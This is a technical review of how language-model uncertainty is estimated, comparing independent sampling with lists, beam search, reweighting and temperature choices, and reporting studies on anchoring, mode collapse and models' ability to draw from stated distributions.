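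However, the sequences do not settle on the output distribution for the plain question, as their lower accuracy shows. The option with the highest share in these sequences was correct for 50% of the commonsense questions, while the answer to the plain prompt was correct for 78%. On two other benchmarks, the sequences scored 46% against 61%, and 63% against 81%. The martingale property requires a steady average, but an average can be steady without matching the output distribution for the plain question.

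Kim and colleagues also tried starting each sequence with five independent samples from the plain prompt. This reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to the level of the plain prompt on all three benchmarks. The effect on calibration was mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, the expected calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on one benchmark, stayed at 0.13 on another and rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on the commonsense questions. They argue that seeding leaves the average belief unchanged, but this is hard to reconcile with a rise in accuracy from 50% to 78%. The sequences are probably copying the seeds. If so, the information comes from the independent samples, and the method again requires the extra computation of collecting them.

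*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to a model's reasoning by regressing the change in the model's belief on its starting belief. For a Bayesian reasoner the slope is zero, because it should be impossible to predict from the starting belief alone which way the evidence will move it.

### Scoring candidates instead of counting them

A list of distinct answers works well as a set of candidates, but counting the answers gives a misleading uncertainty estimate. If the software has access to token probabilities, it can append each candidate to the plain prompt x and multiply the probabilities of the candidate's tokens to get p(y | x). The list then only has to include the plausible answers. If the output distribution is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), scoring a list of A, B and C this way gives an entropy of 0.11 nats, while counting each answer once gives 1.10.

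The product of token probabilities has to include the token that ends the response. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) uses the question of where St. Peter's Basilica is. Suppose a model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, and then either stops (0.6) or adds "city" (0.4). The response "vatican" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for everything else. Without the end token, "vatican" would get 0.8, which also includes every response that goes on to "city". Many uncertainty scores also average the log-probability over the tokens to avoid penalising long answers. Without the end token, exponentiating those averages would give 0.8 and 0.57 here, which add up to more than 1.

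Each score covers one exact wording. Both responses in this example name the same place, so the model gives the answer "the Vatican" a probability of at least 0.8, and up to 1 if the remaining 0.2 consists of other phrasings of the same answer. The method mostly doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers, because the software can score an answer only after one chain of reasoning at a time. For such a model, repeated runs are usually the only practical way to estimate p(y | x).

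Beam search finds candidates and their probabilities together. At each step it keeps the M most likely partial responses, extends each of them, and keeps the M most likely results. It never returns the same response twice, which matters most for short answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten independent samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% when it was eight tokens or longer. Counting these repeats is a way to measure an answer's probability, but an inefficient one when the software could read the probability directly.

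A beam search returns M distinct responses, so weighting them equally would ignore how probable each one is, the same mistake as counting answers in a list. Fadeeva and colleagues instead weight each response by its probability divided by the total probability of all responses in the beam. In their example, a model answers who sang "Thriller". "Michael Jackson" appears in two of five independent samples, which gives a confidence of 0.4. The weighted beam gives 0.58 because it counts "M. Jackson" as agreement.

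Beam search gives the same result every time, so its only error comes from the responses it leaves out. Let m be the total probability of the responses in the beam. The score lies between 0 and 1, so leaving out the rest changes it by at most 1 − m. The standard error of an estimate from M independent samples is at most 1/(2√M). Fadeeva and colleagues use these two bounds to derive a sufficient condition for the beam to have the smaller error, m > 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.842 for M = 10. The condition held for 23% of the trivia questions and for 41% of those with two-token answers. It is stricter than necessary, because the responses outside the beam rarely differ from those inside as much as the worst case assumes.

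Across six datasets, the weighted beam improved a simple disagreement score for all six models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.046 on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. Most of the margins of error are as large as the gains, so the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single comparison. On the two datasets that Fadeeva and colleagues split by length, the advantage disappeared at about seven tokens.

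### Reweighting by importance

Another fix is to let earlier answers influence later ones and then correct for it with weights. The software draws each answer from a distribution q instead of the intended distribution p, and gives it a weight of p/q. Suppose p is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for answers A, B and C, and a penalty for repeating A cuts A's relative probability to a sixth, so that q is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The weights are then 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Ten answers would on average include two As, six Bs and two Cs, with total weights of 6, 3 and 1, which restores the original 60%, 30% and 10%. The estimate is less precise, however, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, in this case to about five.

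Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, apply this to whole responses. While the model writes, a second model estimates how similar in meaning the partial response is to each earlier response, and the software lowers the probability of tokens that would bring it closer to the most similar one. Each response then gets the weight p/q, and the share of each meaning is the sum of the weights of the responses that express it. With 16 responses per question, they used the entropy over meanings to predict errors. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the AUROC rose from 0.68 with ordinary sampling to 0.77 on questions about short stories, from 0.79 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.70 to 0.76 on ambiguous questions. It hardly changed (0.88 to 0.89) on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The effective sample size stayed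 above 40% of the number of responses. The responses have to be generated one after another, which is slower than sampling them in parallel.

In principle, the same weights would correct an ordinary list, with p(yᵢ | x) as the numerator and p(yᵢ | x_list, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) as the denominator. They cannot correct for a strict ban on repetition, because q(A) is 0 once A has appeared, and no finite weight can make up for answers that never occur. For the weights to work, a repetition penalty must leave every answer some chance.

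### Answers never sampled

An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten independent samples 60% of the time. The sampled answers' shares still add up to 1, so any missing answer gets a share of zero and the estimated entropy tends to be too low.

Token probabilities make the missing part easy to compute as 1 minus the total probability of the distinct responses seen so far, like the 0.2 in the Vatican example. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used this remainder alone as an uncertainty score for Falcon-40B-Instruct on 500 trivia questions. It predicted errors about as well as a standard entropy estimate, even with a single sample. They concede that it captures only part of the uncertainty. If a model divides its probability evenly between two answers and both are sampled, the remainder is 0, so the score misses the model's uncertainty between them.

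Without token probabilities, one can estimate the total probability of the answers that were not sampled from the number of answers that occur exactly once. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If n samples contain k different answers, of which f₁ occur once, the samples cover an estimated 1 − f₁/n of the probability. The estimated number of possible answers is k divided by this coverage, or kn/(n − f₁). Suppose ten samples contain Canberra five times, Sydney three times, and Melbourne and Perth once each. The estimated coverage is 80%, and the estimated number of possible answers is 4/0.8 = 5, one more than the samples contain.

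These formulas assume independent samples, so using them on answers from a single list can bias the estimates in either direction. For a list of ten distinct answers, the estimated coverage is 0% and the estimated number of possible answers is infinite. For an anchored list that repeats Canberra ten times, the estimated coverage is 100%, even if the model would often have given another answer in a fresh context.

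### Which temperature to sample at

Independent samples avoid all these problems, but they describe the output distribution only at the temperature that produced them. No single temperature is best for predicting errors. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) found that on trivia questions, entropy over meanings predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.6 for Falcon-40B and 1.0 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. On arithmetic problems, the best temperature for Falcon-40B was 0.3. Finding the best value requires questions with known answers for every new model and task.

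Their alternative is to draw each of five samples at a different temperature, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0. On average, this fell 3.77% short of the best temperature for each case, which they chose with hindsight. A single temperature picked for its average performance on other models and datasets fell 5.34% short, and a random one fell 5.85% short. The gain is modest, but the method only requires that the provider let users set the temperature.

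A temperature that works well for predicting errors may not be the right one for estimating the output distribution. If a product runs at temperature 1, samples at 0.3 come from a more concentrated distribution, and samples pooled across several temperatures come from a mixture that the product never uses. In the earlier example of two tokens whose logits differ by 2, the more likely token has a probability of 88% at temperature 1, but 96% when averaged over the five temperatures. Someone using that average to estimate how often another run would give a different answer would get 4% instead of 12%. Estimating this correctly requires samples from the deployed settings.

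## How earlier answers in a context change later ones

The strength of each effect is an input to the formulas for anchoring and avoidance. Experiments show that both effects occur, and that the task, the model's training and the wording of the prompt influence which one appears. A single list can show both, with answers that differ more in wording than independent samples do but agree more often on the conclusion.

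### Copying an earlier answer

A language model predicts the next token partly by using attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in its context. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier passage similar to the current text and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a first solution contains "the remainder is 147" and the model later writes "the remainder is", an induction head makes 147 more likely, whether or not 147 is correct.

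Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's answers become when it can see its earlier ones, in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. Their models solved the same competition mathematics or coding problem up to eight times in a row. In the simplest version, the only new instruction each time was "Please re-answer." They turned each solution into a vector and took the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding problems, the average similarity was 0.877 among independent samples and 0.966 among solutions written with all the earlier ones in view. For Qwen3-14B on mathematics, the figures were 0.921 and 0.962. Independent samples were less similar in all nine combinations of model and task.

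To test whether context length alone affected accuracy, Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before the coding problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 62.2% without the extra code to 63.2% with the most. The content of the earlier solutions therefore matters more than their length. The model also used far fewer thinking tokens when its context included earlier solutions, averaging under 2,000 in the longest chains. A later answer can thus reuse an earlier one's reasoning without checking it again. In one chain, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used the same faulty shortcut and both arrived at 147, when the correct answer was 735. An agreement rate computed from that chain would count the same mistake twice.

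Qwen3-14B's attention maps show the pattern typical of induction heads, with one diagonal stripe for each earlier solution. The stripes appear whether the earlier solutions are right, wrong or mixed. This fits the copying account well, but Gu and colleagues did not switch the heads off to see whether the copying stopped, so the maps don't prove that these heads cause the copying.

Separate runs do not help much if they all start from the same earlier answers. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a chain of solutions, then wrote several more in parallel, each with the chain in context but not the other new solutions. A single new solution was better than one written from the bare problem, but sampling more of them added little, while sampling more from the bare problem did help. In the notation used earlier, p(y | x, y₁, …, yₖ) can be much more concentrated than p(y | x), and sampling from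 it repeatedly only measures that concentration more precisely. Someone who presses "regenerate" five times at the end of a long chat gets five samples from the chat's distribution, which may make the model look far more certain than it would be in an empty context.

Models do not always copy their earlier answers. When the prompt included error messages from every test that the last program had failed, including tests normally hidden from the model, chains of successive programs did as well as independent samples for two of three models. Those messages contain information that the model did not write itself, which a list of its own answers lacks.

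### Carrying an answer over to another question

An earlier answer can also shift the answer to a different question, which matters when one prompt requests several ratings or forecasts about the same thing. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this on 22 models with downloadable weights, using six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects. For example, "Is chess a sport?" was followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong inserted either Yes or No as the model's answer to the first question and compared the probability of Yes on the second. The two conversations differed by only one token, so that token must account for any change in the probability.

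In 20 of the models, the inserted answer changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 17 percentage points. In the other two, both small, the average changes were 22 and 71 points. The direction of the change varied widely between models. An earlier Yes made a later Yes more likely for every pair of questions in the smallest Qwen3 model, but for only 12% of pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

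A negative shift may follow from the logic of the questions rather than from the model avoiding its earlier answer. For example, a consistent model that has just agreed that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic cannot explain all of the shifts, because their direction also changed while the questions stayed the same. The share of pairs that shifted in the same direction as the first answer was 63%, 74% and 93% in the three base models, and 44%, 52% and 48% in post-trained versions of the same models. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, replacing a system prompt about answering a survey with one about being a helpful assistant raised the share from 12% to 81%. A correction for anchoring worked out under one system prompt could therefore increase the error under another.

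Armstrong also tried to remove the first answer's influence by editing the model's internal activations. The effect runs mostly along a single direction in those activations, and cancelling that direction across a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model, compared with at least 75% when a random direction was cancelled. The edit had side effects that limit its use for making answers in one context independent. Even a gentler version that left the first token alone reversed 34% and 40% of the answers that two Qwen3 models gave to questions asked on their own. The inserted answers were also only one word long, and a model may respond differently to a paragraph that it has written and argued for.

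### Moving away from earlier answers

A request for different answers is the most obvious reason for a model to avoid repeating itself, but it can also do so without being asked. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to sample a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and listed the digits it had already sampled. The prompt didn't forbid repeats, but the digits had small negative correlations with those up to about ten places earlier, so the model tended to move away from recent values. People also repeat digits too rarely when they try to write random ones, so the model may have learned this from text.

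When the note included only the last digit, the model instead alternated between low digits, mainly 1 and 2, and the digit 7, so the correlation changed sign at every step. When one prompt requested 1,024 digits, the output sometimes repeated the same ten-digit pattern. Such a list can contain each digit equally often, but its digits are not independent samples, because a reader could predict the rest from the first ten.

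The difference between the tasks helps explain the contrast with the mathematics problems. A problem with one correct answer favors repeating an earlier answer, while a request for random digits favors varying them. A question such as "Name a US state" doesn't clearly favor either, so only a test could reliably show whether earlier answers make later ones more alike or more varied.

### Different wording, same conclusion

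A request for different answers doesn't specify whether the wording, the calculations or the final answers should differ. Troshin and colleagues measured all three separately. They tested five Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that each have one correct number. The target was five solutions per problem in the independent and iterative protocols, while the list prompt left the number to the model. The wording score is the share of distinct short word sequences in a set of solutions. The calculation score is the share of distinct arithmetic steps, so it is lower when two solutions both compute 9 × 2 = 18 than when they use different calculations.

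Each cell below gives the figures for independent samples, lists and iterative prompting, in that order.

| Model | Usable solutions | Mean accuracy | Wording score | Calculation score | Distinct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.77 / 3.90 / 4.75 | 91% / 90% / 87% | 43 / 68 / 62 | 33 / 56 / 60 | 1.13 / 1.04 / 1.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.23 / 2.81 / 4.87 | 91% / 90% / 91% | 45 / 73 / 63 | 35 / 64 / 80 | 1.06 / 1.03 / 1.03 |
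| Qwen3-14B | 4.90 / 3.58 / 4.96 | 94% / 92% / 73% | 38 / 70 / 70 | 32 / 57 / 59 | 1.05 / 1.05 / 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.98 / 3.09 / 5.00 | 92% / 90% / 89% | 33 / 73 / 60 | 48 / 61 / 56 | 1.10 / 1.04 / 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.67 / 2.27 / 4.17 | 89% / 73% / 87% | 48 / 66 / 68 | 31 / 65 / 62 | 1.24 / 1.19 / 1.16 |

Lists varied more than independent samples in wording and calculation for every model. Yet they contained fewer distinct final answers for four of the five models, and the same number for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-4B, for example, averaged 1.13 distinct answers in independent samples and 1.04 in lists. The models found new methods, as the prompt required, but usually reached the same answer. Measuring uncertainty by the variety of the text would therefore have made the models seem more uncertain in lists, even though their final answers generally varied less.

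Part of each difference comes from the number of solutions. A set of identical solutions gets a calculation score of about 50 if there are two of them and 20 if there are five, so shorter lists tend to score higher. They also have fewer chances to include a differing answer. Iterative prompting provides a fairer comparison, because it produced about as many usable solutions from Qwen3-4B as independent sampling did. Its wording score (62 against 43) and calculation score (60 against 33) were still much higher, and it still gave fewer distinct answers (1.07 against 1.13). For the list, we can roughly correct for length by assuming that extra answers grow in proportion to the number of solutions. Independent sets of 3.9 solutions would then have contained about 1.11 distinct answers, which is closer to the lists' 1.04 but still higher.

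The accuracy figures show where the missing disagreement went. When Qwen3-4B answered independently, all its solutions were correct on 86% of problems and at least one was correct on 95%. The set was therefore mixed on 9% of problems and entirely wrong on 5%. In lists, the set was mixed on only 3% and entirely wrong on 9%. A mixed set is what warns a user that something is amiss, and lists provided fewer such warnings while failing completely more often. (Troshin and colleagues write that lists had the widest gap between their best and worst solutions, but in their own figures this holds only for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.)

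The single chain of thinking behind each list may partly explain the drop, but it can't be the only cause, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no separate thinking stage and its number of distinct answers also fell, from 1.10 to 1.04. Its later solutions could still draw on the earlier ones, as in the chains that re-answer a problem. The experiment does not separate these two causes. A follow-up could do so by letting a model think once, copying its thinking into several contexts, and having it write one answer in each.

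Qwen3-14B had the opposite problem under iterative prompting. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 73%, and its distinct answers rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The model clearly could solve these problems, so much of the new disagreement must come from the protocol. Pressure to write something new may have caused errors. Troshin and colleagues also note that some of the lost accuracy comes from answers their software failed to extract, but they do not say how much.

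All of these results come from one easy dataset. Accuracy is around 90%, so most problems leave little room for answers to disagree under any protocol, and the differences in final answers come from a small share of problems. Harder problems, where the model is more uncertain, would better test whether lists understate uncertainty.

### Copying as a sign of missing knowledge

How strongly an earlier answer influences a later one can also indicate what a model knows. A model that has learned Australia's capital thoroughly should still answer Canberra after a prompt that contains "Sydney", while one with only a vague idea may repeat whatever answer the prompt contains. Strong copying would then suggest that the model lacks knowledge. An absence of copying would suggest either that the model knows the answer well or that the question has several valid answers, in which case an earlier one is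 no reason to change the probabilities.

The synthetic experiment in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* shows that a model can learn this behaviour. The researchers trained a model with about 100 million parameters on questions made of binary digits. The first digit indicated the type of question, the next ones identified the question, and the answer was 0 or 1. For one type, the answer was set at random once, before training, so the model could in principle memorise it, while for the other it was a new coin toss every time. Training prompts sometimes contained the same question twice, so the model could learn when copying the earlier answer improves its prediction.

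In the examples the researchers show, the trained model initially gave about equal probabilities to 0 and 1 on both types of question. They then added a copy of the question with an answer before the original question. On questions with a fixed answer, the model shifted probability towards the provided answer, even if it was wrong. On coin-toss questions, its probabilities did not change. The entropy of the initial distributions therefore could not have distinguished ignorance from randomness, but the model's response to the provided answer did.

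Real text has no digit that marks the type of question, so the researchers used a much larger LLaMA model to label uncertainty in Wikipedia articles. Where the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was uncertain about the next token, they labelled the uncertainty as missing knowledge if the larger model was almost sure of the token. They then gave the small model the passage completed with one of its own guesses, followed by the passage again, and measured how concentrated its next prediction became. When the larger model had 30 billion parameters, this measure separated the two kinds of uncertainty with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the small model's original entropy.

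That signal is real but modest, and it depended on the prompt and the model. The prompt needs a special token between the hint and the passage to mark the start of a new document. Without a separator, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56 in one comparison. On Pythia, another family of models, the method's AUROC was no higher than 0.54. The need for a separator is a problem for lists, whose answers all belong to one document. An earlier item in the same list may not look like outside evidence the way a hint from a separate document does.

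Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to apply the idea to whole answers. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the procedure and adapt it to programs. It first samples several answers to the plain prompt. It then adds each answer to the prompt in turn and obtains the probabilities of the answers again. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives a joint distribution over pairs:

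Q(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x_iter, y₁)

The score is the mutual information between the first and second answers,

I = Σ Q(y₁, y₂) log [Q(y₁, y₂) / (Q₁(y₁) × Q₂(y₂))],

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the distributions of the first and second answers taken separately, and the sum covers all pairs. It is zero if the second answer does not depend on the first. Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 50% each, and repeats whichever one the prompt contains 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the model names Texas or California with equal probability and pays no attention to the state it named before, the mutual information is 0, although the entropy of the first answer is 1 bit in both cases.

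A standard identity turns this score into a lower bound. Assume that correct answers do not influence one another, so that the true distribution of a pair is p*(y₁) × p*(y₂). The divergence of the model's joint distribution from the truth then splits into three parts:

KL(Q‖p* × p*) = I + KL(Q₁‖p*) + KL(Q₂‖p*)

KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side, the model's error about pairs of answers, is at least the mutual information I, whatever the truth is. This does not conflict with the proof by Tomov and colleagues that a single output distribution cannot reveal epistemic uncertainty, because the bound uses a second distribution and assumes independence. But the bound guarantees little. If a model answers Sydney every time, both before and after a hint, the mutual information is 0 and the bound does not detect that the model is completely wrong.

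The bound can also be positive for a model with no gap in its knowledge. For example, a model's first answer may follow the true distribution exactly while its second often copies the first. The joint distribution is then wrong, even though each answer on its own is as good as it could be. A model that avoids repeating its first answer can also have a positive bound, because mutual information measures how strongly the answers depend on each other, not whether the second repeats or avoids the first. A model that always names California after Texas and Texas after California gets the full 1 bit, even though both answers are correct. The bound applies only if the second prompt does not ask for a different answer, because such a request makes the true answers dependent.

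Sharma and David tested the version for code on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, using two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the smaller CodeGen. They sampled five programs per problem and grouped those that behaved alike, using software that searches for an input on which two programs differ. The correlation between mutual information and the share of tests passed was −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones for GPT-3.5, and −0.17 for CodeGen. An entropy score based only on the plain prompt did much better on the easy problems with GPT-3.5, at −0.56, and somewhat better with CodeGen, at −0.24.

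Sharma and David suggest that the correlations were weak because the programming problems were unambiguous, so the answers had no harmless variety for mutual information to filter out. That is plausible, but an error in the calculation may be a simpler explanation. In their worked example, three programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the reported mutual information is 2.18 nats. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the first answer, which is about 0.005 nats here. If the experiments contain the same error, the weak correlations are poor evidence against the method.

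### Finding other readings of a question

Dependence between answers could also help a model notice readings of a question that it would otherwise miss. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a passage that names Bohemia among the rulers of Silesia. A user asks "What other state ruled it?", which could refer to the state before Bohemia, the one after it or the ruler in the 14th century. They compared independent samples with lists of up to five answers on 123 such ambiguous questions, using one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

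| Method | Questions with every valid answer found | Valid answers found | Given answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.6% | 35.0% | 62.6% |
| Five independent samples | 17.9% | 41.9% | 62.0% |
| Ten independent samples | 18.7% | 43.8% | 62.6% |
| List after written reasoning | 35.8% | 58.5% | 42.6% |
| List without reasoning | 14.6% | 41.5% | 43.0% |

Listing answers after written reasoning produced every valid answer about twice as often as ten independent samples did. Saparina and Lapata attribute this to dependence, because the model can take account of the answers already on the list when it adds a new one. However, only their list prompt includes a warning that the question may be ambiguous and an instruction to consider other readings first. Without the written reasoning, the list included every valid answer for 18 questions, compared with 22 for five independent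 samples. Thinking about ambiguity before answering therefore probably helped more than seeing earlier answers. A fair test would give independent samples the same warning and room for reasoning.

The gain was also much smaller on a second task, in which the model turned ambiguous requests into database queries. Five or ten independent samples did not find every valid query for any of the 131 requests, and the list with reasoning found them all for only three.

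Lists also included many more wrong answers. On questions with only one valid answer, 40% of the answers in lists with reasoning were valid, compared with 68% for five independent samples. The extra answers would look like uncertainty to anyone measuring the spread of the list, even when the question had only one reading.

Saparina and Lapata conclude that the model's output distribution does not capture the ambiguity. Their sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, which may have made the independent samples somewhat less varied than the full distribution. But if a product uses the same settings, the samples correctly show that the model will usually interpret the plain question the same way across runs.

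## Drawing from a distribution and describing it

The experiments so far compared lists with independent samples. When a prompt specifies a target distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, researchers can also compare both protocols with that target. Current models mostly match the target in a list but mostly miss it in separate calls. Whether this makes the list a better measure of uncertainty depends on what the list measures.

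### One answer per call

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one answer per call and made 200 calls per target at temperature 1. When the target was 70/30, GPT-4o answered A every time, and this result was typical.

| Target | What GPT-4o wrote |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 in every call |
| A 70%, B 30% | A in every call |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The likeliest option in 98% of calls |
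| 1 or 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in every call |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The likeliest option in every call |
| 1 to 5 at 20% each | One digit in 94% of calls |

The stated distribution determined which answer the model gave, but not how often. The model never wrote the forbidden 2, 3 or 4, and when Jang and colleagues swapped the target to 30% A and 70% B, it wrote B in all 200 calls.

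The problem lies in the token probabilities, so changing the sampling settings barely helps. For a 70/30 split, the logits of A and B should differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. They differed by 6.5 without the instruction stating this target and by 14.75 with it, so the instruction made the model's choice more lopsided. With a gap of 14.75, getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the provider's maximum is 2.

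Rewording the prompt did not help much either. Across five targets, the plain request had an average total variation distance of 0.52, and seven modified prompts scored between 0.43 and 0.52. One of these described the model's earlier bias, and one gave 20 examples in the right proportions. Another told the model to write out the cumulative probabilities, pick a random number between 0 and 1, and choose the option whose range contained it. On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o followed this procedure correctly in every call but always answered A, because its "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it wrote 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it wrote 37 in 52%.

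### Counting out a list

The same model did far better when one call covered the whole distribution. Jang and colleagues asked it for lists of 20 examples matching each target and pooled ten lists. The average distance from the target was 0.03, the same as when the model wrote the probabilities and ordinary software drew 200 answers from them.

That is too accurate for random draws. With 200 draws, a perfect sampler would miss these five targets by about 0.04 on average. When the target was equal shares for the digits 1 to 5, the pooled lists contained each digit exactly 40 times, which would happen in about one of every 28,000 sets of 200 random draws.

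Jang and colleagues tested how the error depends on length by requesting lists of one to 20 items, 40 of each length. The table gives the distance from the target.

| Target | 1 item | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 at 20% each | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
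| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

More independent draws would not have removed these errors. In the lists, most of the error is gone by the second or fifth item. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model stops sampling and starts counting once the list is long enough to have a recognizable shape.

The last row of the table fits this reading closely. Always writing the most likely option gives an error of 0.50, and writing the two most likely options once each gives 0.30. With five items, no single list can get closer than 0.20, because matching the target would take two and a half copies of one option and half a copy of each of three others. With ten items, the model can write the options five, two, one, one and one times, and the error is almost zero.

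The order of the items supports the same conclusion. For each target, the ten lists of 20 had nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher. The model tended to alternate heads and tails for the fair coin, and it grouped identical answers together for the 50/20/10/10/10 target. The probabilities mᵢ(a) average to the target across positions, but the answer at any one position is almost fixed. A researcher who treats the first item of each list as a random draw will therefore get nearly the same answer every time, and ten pooled lists are closer to ten copies of one list than to 200 independent draws.

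### How post-training changes the draws

Base models are better than post-trained models at drawing one answer at a time, though still not good at it. Over five targets, the mean distance from the target was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the post-trained version. The corresponding distances were 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Post-trained models did better on some individual targets. For example, the post-trained Llama was within 0.02 of the 70/30 split, while its base version missed by 0.15.

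The developers of OLMo-2 released the model from each stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the error at each one. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues, who named verbalized sampling, attribute mode collapse largely to raters who prefer familiar text. Raters' preferences are unlikely to be the whole cause here, since the error had already risen before the stage that used them.

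The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the post-trained models had none, which weakens the comparison between them. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they kept the prompt fixed and scaled the change that post-training had made to the weights. For Qwen2.5, the mean distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times as much. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining but no instruction tuning scored 0.17, so more training does not in itself increase the distance.

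Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in the logits. They turned off Qwen3-8B's thinking, asked for a random digit and read the model's probabilities for the first token. The post-trained model gave one digit a probability of 66%, while the base version gave no digit more than 14%.

### Newer models and harder targets

Newer models still collapse, though to different degrees. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other post-trained models. Separate calls missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists of 20 came within 0.05 of it in all 25. With separate calls, the average distance from the target was 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 wrote 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up only 11% of its answers.

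A collapsed distribution can make a model's choices easy to exploit. Gu and colleagues had Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers per request, and told them to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who noticed this could succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random patrol. Gemini 3.5 Flash was just as easy to exploit.

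Lists match a target distribution less well when the model can't get the proportions right by counting. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 standard distributions, either in one response or in 1,000 separate calls. A model passed a distribution if a statistical test could not distinguish its numbers from real samples. In separate calls, ten models passed none of the distributions and the other passed one. In one response, the median model passed one and the best passed six. In two models tested with up to 2,000 numbers per response, the error grew once the lists exceeded about 1,000 numbers.

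*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Its 448 problems include named distributions, short programs with random output and everyday scenarios, such as how many of six components fail an inspection. Many of the prompts do not name the distribution, so the model has to work it out. A model passes a problem if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers, does not reject the hypothesis that 100 of its answers came from the true distribution. When each answer came from a separate call, the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33% of the problems. GPT-4o passed 24%, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, so newer models were not consistently better. With only two answers per problem, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both passed 98%, so a couple of plausible answers reveal little about whether a model can sample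 from a distribution.

On the text and code problems, Abaskohi and colleagues also asked for lists of 10 or 35 values and merged them until they had 100. The table shows the share of problems passed.

| Model | Separate calls | Lists of 10 | Lists of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | 35% | 52% | 41% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 16% | 31% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 4% | 1% |

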